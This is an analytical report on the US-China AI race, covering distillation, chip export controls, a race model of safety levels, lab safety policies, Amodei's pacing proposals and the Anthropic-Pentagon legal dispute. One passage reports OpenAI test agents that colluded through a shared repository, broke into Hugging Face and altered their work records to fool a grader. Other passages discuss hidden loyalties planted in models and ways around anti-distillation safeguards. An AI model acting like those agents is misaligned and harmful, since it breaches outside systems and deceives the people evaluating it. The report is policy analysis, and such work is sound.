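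The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped, because a million questions about hard programming problems might improve a model far more than a million requests for birthday poems. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind because each one follows a round of distillation. That is possible, but a steady shortage of chips would also produce a steady gap. War on the Rocks, which takes the threat seriously, concedes that measuring distillation's share of China's progress would be complex. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is therefore useful, but little direct evidence supports it.

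Distillation is also only one way for a lab to stay close behind the leader. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to save effort. A lab that stays a few months behind can read about methods that others have already shown to work, and can buy older training data at a fraction of the original price. But it can't easily overtake the leader this way. Epoch AI argues that a lab with fewer chips can pass the leader only by finding better methods sooner. ChinaTalk doubts that it will, because the lab with more chips can run more experiments.

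Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal their models' full reasoning, run software that flags attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

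Those effects are large, but the companies measured them themselves, and neither measurement shows that any Chinese model has become worse. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, in which some sellers also sell their users' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

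Programming is the hardest skill to protect from copying. When Claude works as a coding agent, the customer has to see which files it opens, what it changes and which tests it runs, since much of this happens on the customer's own computer. A Chinese lab can record those actions, run the tests to see which attempts worked, and train on the successful ones without seeing Claude's reasoning. In the February disclosure, MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. Programming may also be where the lead matters most, because a lab needs these skills to automate its own research or write software to break into networks.

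### Whether chip controls slow China down

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls raise costs and affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. Supporters of the controls don't claim that they stop China from building good models. A Chinese lab can gather enough chips for one impressive model and still not have enough to run hundreds of experiments or serve millions of customers.

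The companies affected seem to agree that the shortage is real. Anthropic points out that executives at leading Chinese labs name computing power as a chief constraint and blame the controls. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that computing power had become even harder for Chinese companies to get. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to them in other Asian countries, data centres there had idle capacity, and Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases.

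But controls are only part of the reason for the shortage. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan also blamed a lack of capital, particularly at start-ups. The Stanford index put private AI investment in 2025 at $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese state funding, but Chinese labs would probably still have fewer chips than American ones even if Washington lifted every restriction.

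Huang counters that controls push China to make its own chips, and he has said that China is "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025) agree in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese chips have been closing the gap on several measures, but they think major bottlenecks remain. According to Anthropic, China still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst is more impressed by how well Chinese developers adapt their models to the hardware they can get, and doubts that American supremacy is stable.

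Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls of 2022. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the controls gave Beijing the idea, but a weaker one to Huang, whose point is about customers. A subsidised factory improves its chips sooner if customers have to buy the early ones, and DeepSeek is now moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. The controls could well hold back Chinese models in 2026 but help Chinese chipmakers in 2030.

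Kimi K3 may be evidence for both sides. The White House says that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and used illicitly obtained data. If that is true, the controls failed to keep the chips from a leading Chinese lab, but the lab still thought in 2026 that American chips were worth the trouble of obtaining abroad.

Electricity and talent matter less to the gap than people often think. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that power can't replace missing chips. Well-known researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

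The next year may not settle the argument about controls, because the curbs on chip rental and the defences against distillation both tightened in the autumn of 2026. If the gap grows in 2027, supporters of each measure will claim the credit, and nobody will be able to tell from the test scores which measure was responsible.

### What a few months would buy

A lead of months looks too short to matter for most military purposes. The Cipher Brief argues that it is "effectively meaningless" because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. If the American army needs three years to adopt a model and the Chinese army needs two, China will have the better model in the field even though its labs are seven months behind. But Anthropic expects new abilities to reach the battlefield in weeks. It reports that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned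 vehicles, which is evidence that the military wants the technology but not that it can deploy it quickly. In a report summarised in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), the Center for a New American Security judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment.

Hacking is the most plausible exception, because an attacker needs only a model and a network connection, and even a few months' head start on repairs could help. But Chinese models may also be closest in hacking. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind, and Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders and a planted way in, so these results don't show what either country could do to a real power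 grid.

The economic value of the lead is easier to observe, because customers pay for it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. They also judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind that revenue growth. Being first at a task may therefore earn a lab a premium only until cheaper models can do it too.

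Price could matter more than the lead for ordinary work. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. The Decoder notes that Cursor, an American coding company, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, and suggests that businesses may prefer a cheap model that is "good enough" to an expensive one that is the best. A company sorting invoices won't pay extra for a model that is eight months ahead at mathematics, but a drug company might pay a great deal for one that finds a compound the cheaper model misses. Nobody yet knows how much of the economy is like the drug company, partly because businesses still can't reliably measure what these models add to their productivity, as The Decoder points out.

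## What national rivalry does to safety practice

A lab that is six months ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing its models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China partly "to buy more time to manage risks". Opponents of the race doubt that labs will use the time this way, because the rivalry that makes a lead valuable also makes every delay look dangerous. Both arguments are consistent with a short mathematical model that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013.

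### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

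A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. The runner-up's AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − *d*, which is also the value of overtaking. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it ahead, which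 is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the model, disaster is more likely than not when the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety, as critics of the race would expect, but so does doubling the lead, as Amodei would expect.

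The two camps disagree about policies that change both the lead and enmity. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, but they may also convince the Chinese government that America wants to hold China back. If a policy raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. In this model, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if it grows by a larger percentage than enmity does.

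The paper gives every team the same level of enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity matters in the derivation. So while the United States leads, the relevant enmity is China's, meaning how bad China considers an American victory. American fear of a Chinese victory has no direct effect.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 face a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and a 67% chance if both know both. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Public rankings of AI models might therefore do some harm. But openness could also let rivals check each other's precautions and agree to take more, a major benefit that the model leaves out.

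The model is crude in other ways. It has a single finish line, and every precaution slows a lab down. The leader takes every precaution it can without losing its lead, whereas a real lab with a comfortable lead might release more products instead.

### How labs changed their safety policies

In the model, each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the other until neither gains by cutting further. OpenAI allowed for a limited version of that response in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

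The clause makes some sense for misuse. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will use the least protected model available, so strict safeguards on other models achieve less. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control. If a rival releases a model that might escape its makers' control, a second such model from OpenAI adds a new danger, however bad the first one is.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged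 both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This is roughly how a team in the race model would behave, since only the leader's precautions affect the outcome. But a company that can always find a rival close behind may never decide that it is far enough ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought the change was understandable but worried that danger could now grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Outsiders could at least hold the company to the earlier fixed rule to stop.

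Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

Neither policy mentions China. Both refer to competitors in general, and the nearest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic are each other and Google.

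Supporters of an American lead also argue that Chinese labs would be more reckless if they led. Chinese labs' weak record of publishing test results supports this, but some have made safety pledges. Zhipu signed the international safety commitments that governments and companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. These pledges are voluntary, like most American ones.

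A lab's nationality also predicts its safety record less well than the safety argument for an American lead requires. In its December 2025 index of companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the AI race, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. It gave xAI and Meta grades in the D range, close to those of the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek. If xAI or Meta led the field, the argument would be much weaker.

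### What safety rules cost

Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, tried to estimate how much of its AI lead the United States would lose by adopting the rules that American safety advocates were asking for in 2025. These rules included publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether models could hack infrastructure or help build biological weapons.

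Two nonprofits that did such tests, METR and Apollo Research, had annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. Alexander supposed that a large lab would need $25 million for the same work. If training a leading model cost $25 billion, testing would add 0.1%. People inside the labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the added cost to about 1%. He guessed that the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, would bring it to about 2%.

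Some safety rules might even lengthen America's lead over China. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle, and a data centre secured against an escaping AI is also harder for a Chinese spy to enter. Alexander was more worried about rules on ordinary users of AI, such as a Colorado law requiring schools and businesses to assess their systems for discrimination every year. He worried about these because he thought China's best chance was to put slightly worse models to use faster.

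Alexander also compared safety rules with chip sales, using projections from the Institute for Progress. Without smuggling, the United States would have added 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Large exports of advanced chips could have cut that to about twice as much. Anyone who opposes a 1% testing cost because of China but supports those exports needs to explain why the smaller loss matters more. Alexander names David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, as holding both positions.

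These sums cover paperwork and testing, but not a deliberate slowdown, which labs and governments began to discuss seriously in 2026 and which could cost far more. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the US can afford one. He puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the work, a country with nine times the computing power can run far more AI researchers, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

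Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not. If four American companies of equal size shared a ninefold advantage, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. A company that gave up half of its computing power would lose most of that lead.

### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, though earlier in the year he had called a substantial one untenable. He gives two reasons for the change in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second is what OpenAI's agents had done in July.

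OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts how the agents began to communicate through a shared software repository. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers, and altered records of their work to fool the automated grader. Nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

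By pacing he means slowing the improvement of models enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping their training. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its precautions and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
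3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

The steps need not happen in that order. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, it would have to meet specific safety requirements before its developer could go further. Labs would use the extra time to run their systems more securely, train models to behave better, learn what happens inside them, and improve their tests.

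Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. He compares studying the risks of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something to study. He believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

The wish to stay ahead of China limits how much of that time the plan can provide. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. Most estimates put that lead at four to nine months, less than the year or two he hopes for. To get the rest, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too, unless American caution alone slowed Chinese labs.

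The essay therefore repeats Anthropic's requests for tighter controls on chips, smuggling and distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that it urges democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". That goal is hard to reconcile with pacing, which would use up some of the lead.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* complains that Amodei never resolves the tension between slowing down and widening America's lead over China. He could do both if chip controls delayed Chinese labs more than pacing delayed American ones. But the essay cites a newer model of a two-player race in which the player behind stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not have that effect.

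Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that Chinese AI will obey the state that builds it. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control, and adds that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". Amodei's claim in the same passage that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is more open to criticism, since an American company's failure to prevent one partly prompted the essay.

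### The November essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he now outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or approved auditors would test the models and could block unsafe ones, and evaluators would work inside the labs. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Regulators could also stop a model from advancing past a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

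The waiting period could delay a lab more than any of the other rules. A lab that built three models in a row and did nothing useful during each wait would lose six to nine months, about the whole American lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and because slower releases would also hold back Chinese labs, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues.

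Anthropic had already adopted milder versions of some of these rules. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed the start of its next flagship model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. It also moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and fixed over 18,000 security weaknesses in its own systems.

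Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that a lab can slow down without an agreement. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, and a much larger share of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI or Google. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the delay has slowed the improvement of its models. Anthropic might not have delayed if it had fallen behind.

### The replies from Washington

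Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the September essay, but President Trump did not. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also opposed slowing down because the United States had to stay ahead of China.

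Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a more surprising answer when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, in which he wrote that the two companies were the frontier and could slow it down whenever they liked, without permission from Washington, relief from competition law or a new regulator. He argued that a company whose model caused a serious cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits, and that customers wanted reliable products anyway. If the companies made regulation a condition of slowing down, he wrote, the public would see it as blackmail.

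Sacks is right that a lab can act alone, as Anthropic later showed. His argument about customers also weakens the race model, in which every precaution puts a team further behind. But he wants the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence while telling them to stop pretending that competition law has to change. Competition law is meant to prevent this kind of agreement, in which the two leading companies hold back their products. Thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

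The answer is also hard to reconcile with what Sacks has said about China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". If he still believes that, he should be alarmed when the leading companies slow down, with or without a regulator.

### Who would gain from pacing

Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in the UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The strength of the claim that a slowdown would help China depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying American models. The claim would be weaker if Washington tightened the chip controls during the slowdown, as Amodei wants.

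Other critics think pacing would mainly benefit Anthropic. The American Conservative argues that rules a rich company can easily meet would stifle new ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but Open Philanthropy has partly funded it. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a more ordinary conflict of interest because Anthropic is paying its own evaluator.

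Safety rules that slow only the leading developers help those behind them, whether that is DeepSeek or a start-up in Texas. But rules could help both China and incumbents, as critics charge, if they bound small American developers and left Chinese ones free. Lawmakers can avoid much of that problem by exempting small companies. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would scale its audits to a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN.

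The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but doesn't want him in charge. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). In a summary of the piece, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He also rejects the comparison between evaluators in labs and supervisors in banks, because banks listen to supervisors when the government can punish them, and METR can't punish anyone.

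Some on the left think even a binding version would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

The public would accept much stricter rules than the president does. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. Democrats won large majorities in Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and about 250 in the House, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

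### The White House Accord

The measures Washington has adopted so far are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and chemical and biological dangers. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it. An independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

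Trump called the Accord "morally binding". However, it sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The companies may therefore be able to choose and pay their own auditors. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

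On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will monitor its models, including how it will keep them from entering computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

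These controls are aimed at failures like the one in July and could help if the auditors are good, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could meet every deadline and still use each new model to build the next as fast as it can. At the signing, Trump again described AI as a contest with a winner, a loser and probably no second place.

### National rivalry and commercial rivalry

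The evidence on American labs' own conduct suggests that their safety shortcuts come mostly from commercial rivalry rather than the race with China. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revised policy would apply even if every competitor were American. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was then competing for customers and investors with Anthropic, which had overtaken it commercially. Basu's account of the report does not connect the executives' decision with China. Amodei writes that "commercial incentives" can drive a race to the bottom, and Karpf agrees.

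National rivalry has had a clearer effect on what governments are willing to require. It is one of Trump's main reasons for refusing to slow AI down, and it limits how far Amodei would go without Beijing. Companies also cite it when they lobby against rules that would cost them money, and so present some commercial concerns to Congress as national security concerns. Commercial and national rivalry overlap in the market as well. A cheap Chinese model that takes customers from OpenAI puts pressure on the company whether or not anyone in Washington cares which country wins.

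In the race model, a commercial rival can matter more than a hostile state. Suppose a leading American lab is 0.3 ahead of a Chinese lab with an enmity of 1, and 0.05 ahead of another American lab. The Chinese lab limits the leader's safety to 0.3. If the American rival has an enmity of 0.1, it limits the leader's safety to 0.5, so the Chinese lab is the tighter limit. If the American rival's enmity is 0.25, it limits the leader's safety to 0.2 and becomes the bigger problem, because it is so close behind, even though it minds losing far less than the Chinese lab does.

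A law that held all American labs to the same precautions would largely remove the second limit without any agreement with China. The leader could then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.3 before the Chinese lab had a reason to overtake it.

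## Whether a lab can refuse some of its government's demands

A lab that helps its own government must decide what, if anything, it will refuse to do. Pentagon officials think an AI supplier should agree to anything the law allows. Anthropic is as keen as they are for America to stay ahead of China, but in early 2026 it lost its Pentagon business because it refused to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. Courts have since ruled both for and against the company.

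### The case for accepting any lawful use

American voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth relied on this point when he accused Anthropic in a post of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post. Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and the courts interpret them. If a supplier adds its own rules, unelected people help decide how the country fights.

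A supplier's rules could also get soldiers killed. Suppose forty drones are closing on a frigate, and the crew has ninety seconds to shoot them down. The ship's software can pick targets faster than any sailor, but its maker forbids it to fire without a human decision unless the company grants an exception, and the crew has no time to call and ask for one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed this kind of arrangement in December 2025, in which officials would call the company in real time before crossing one of its limits.

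Michael made a broader argument in a November 2026 CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. This argument is hard to reconcile with the case the Pentagon had just won, because Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

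Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska add an argument from gratitude in their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*. They say government research and military contracts made Silicon Valley possible, so its engineers have a duty to help defend the country instead of building shopping and advertising apps. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon and so profits from defense work.

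The argument from gratitude is the weakest of these, because a duty to help defend a country doesn't oblige a company to sell every product on whatever terms the current administration prefers. Anthropic had already accepted a duty to help, and it was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

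The argument from elections is better, but it mainly supports the government's right to choose its suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's models. If Hegseth had accepted, elected officials would have kept control of every military decision and lost the use of one product. The frigate is a harder case, because a crew can't change its software during an attack.

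### The case for limits

"Lawful" is a weak standard when the law is older than the technology. American agencies buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, though they generally need one to demand similar records from a phone company. Suppose an agency buys a year of records for every phone in Phoenix. Ten years ago it would have needed thousands of analysts to work out who visits which mosque, union office or clinic, so most of the data would have gone unread. A model could do that work in days without anyone breaking a clear rule.

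Amodei made this point in an email to Michael, writing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions, given the consequences of a mistake. The objection could lapse if models became reliable enough. The law would not necessarily prevent the Pentagon from using Claude this way, because its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and appropriate human judgment but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Pentagon officials also have reason to share Anthropic's concern, since soldiers depend on their weapons to hit the right targets. Hegseth called the company's concerns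 "understandable" in a private meeting, according to its head of policy, and the government did not dispute the account.

The worst danger is that a government could use AI to escape control by its own citizens. Like Amodei, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a few people take power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

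- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey them personally, whatever the law requires.
- Somebody could secretly build a loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps to design.
- A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and they want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems, and armed forces to buy from more than one developer.

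A coup is illegal, so "any lawful use" formally excludes it. But the officials planning one would also decide what was lawful until a court ruled otherwise, and that ruling might come too late. A model that refused on its own could do so before any court ruled.

The same analysis applies to labs, where an executive could plant a hidden loyalty in a model more easily than a president could order one, because the executive employs the people who train it. The danger of coups is therefore a good argument for limits that outsiders can read and test, rather than for limits left to a company's discretion. Anthropic's two bans were at least written in a contract that the Pentagon had agreed to through its suppliers.

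### From a contract to an ultimatum

The dispute followed more than a year of apparently successful work. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won its two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

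By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, both of which its commercial terms restricted. The Pentagon terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court found no sign that the Pentagon had considered these limits a security risk before March 2026.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and Amodei and Michael spent the winter exchanging drafts. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

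That month American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. An Anthropic executive then asked a military software supplier about Claude's part in an operation that media reports identified as Maduro's capture. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

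On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, even though the second implied that the military could not do without it.

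Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day.

Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His message suggests that he did not think the company was likely to commit sabotage.

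### Two laws and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. It won a preliminary order in California on 26 March, but on 8 April the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of managing the Pentagon's technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

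The final rulings also went opposite ways, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
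| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | California, 27 August: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that an American company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary plotting sabotage. Congress wrote Section 3252 for hidden threats such as malicious code. Lin also found serious faults in how the Pentagon reached its decision. The department's case rested entirely on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision, while Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon's own rules require its intelligence chief to make that assessment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on all business with Anthropic.

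In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They accepted that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Lin could reasonably find Anthropic had none. But they saw no such requirement in Section 4713, which Congress passed in 2018 with broader wording. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges would resolve any ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

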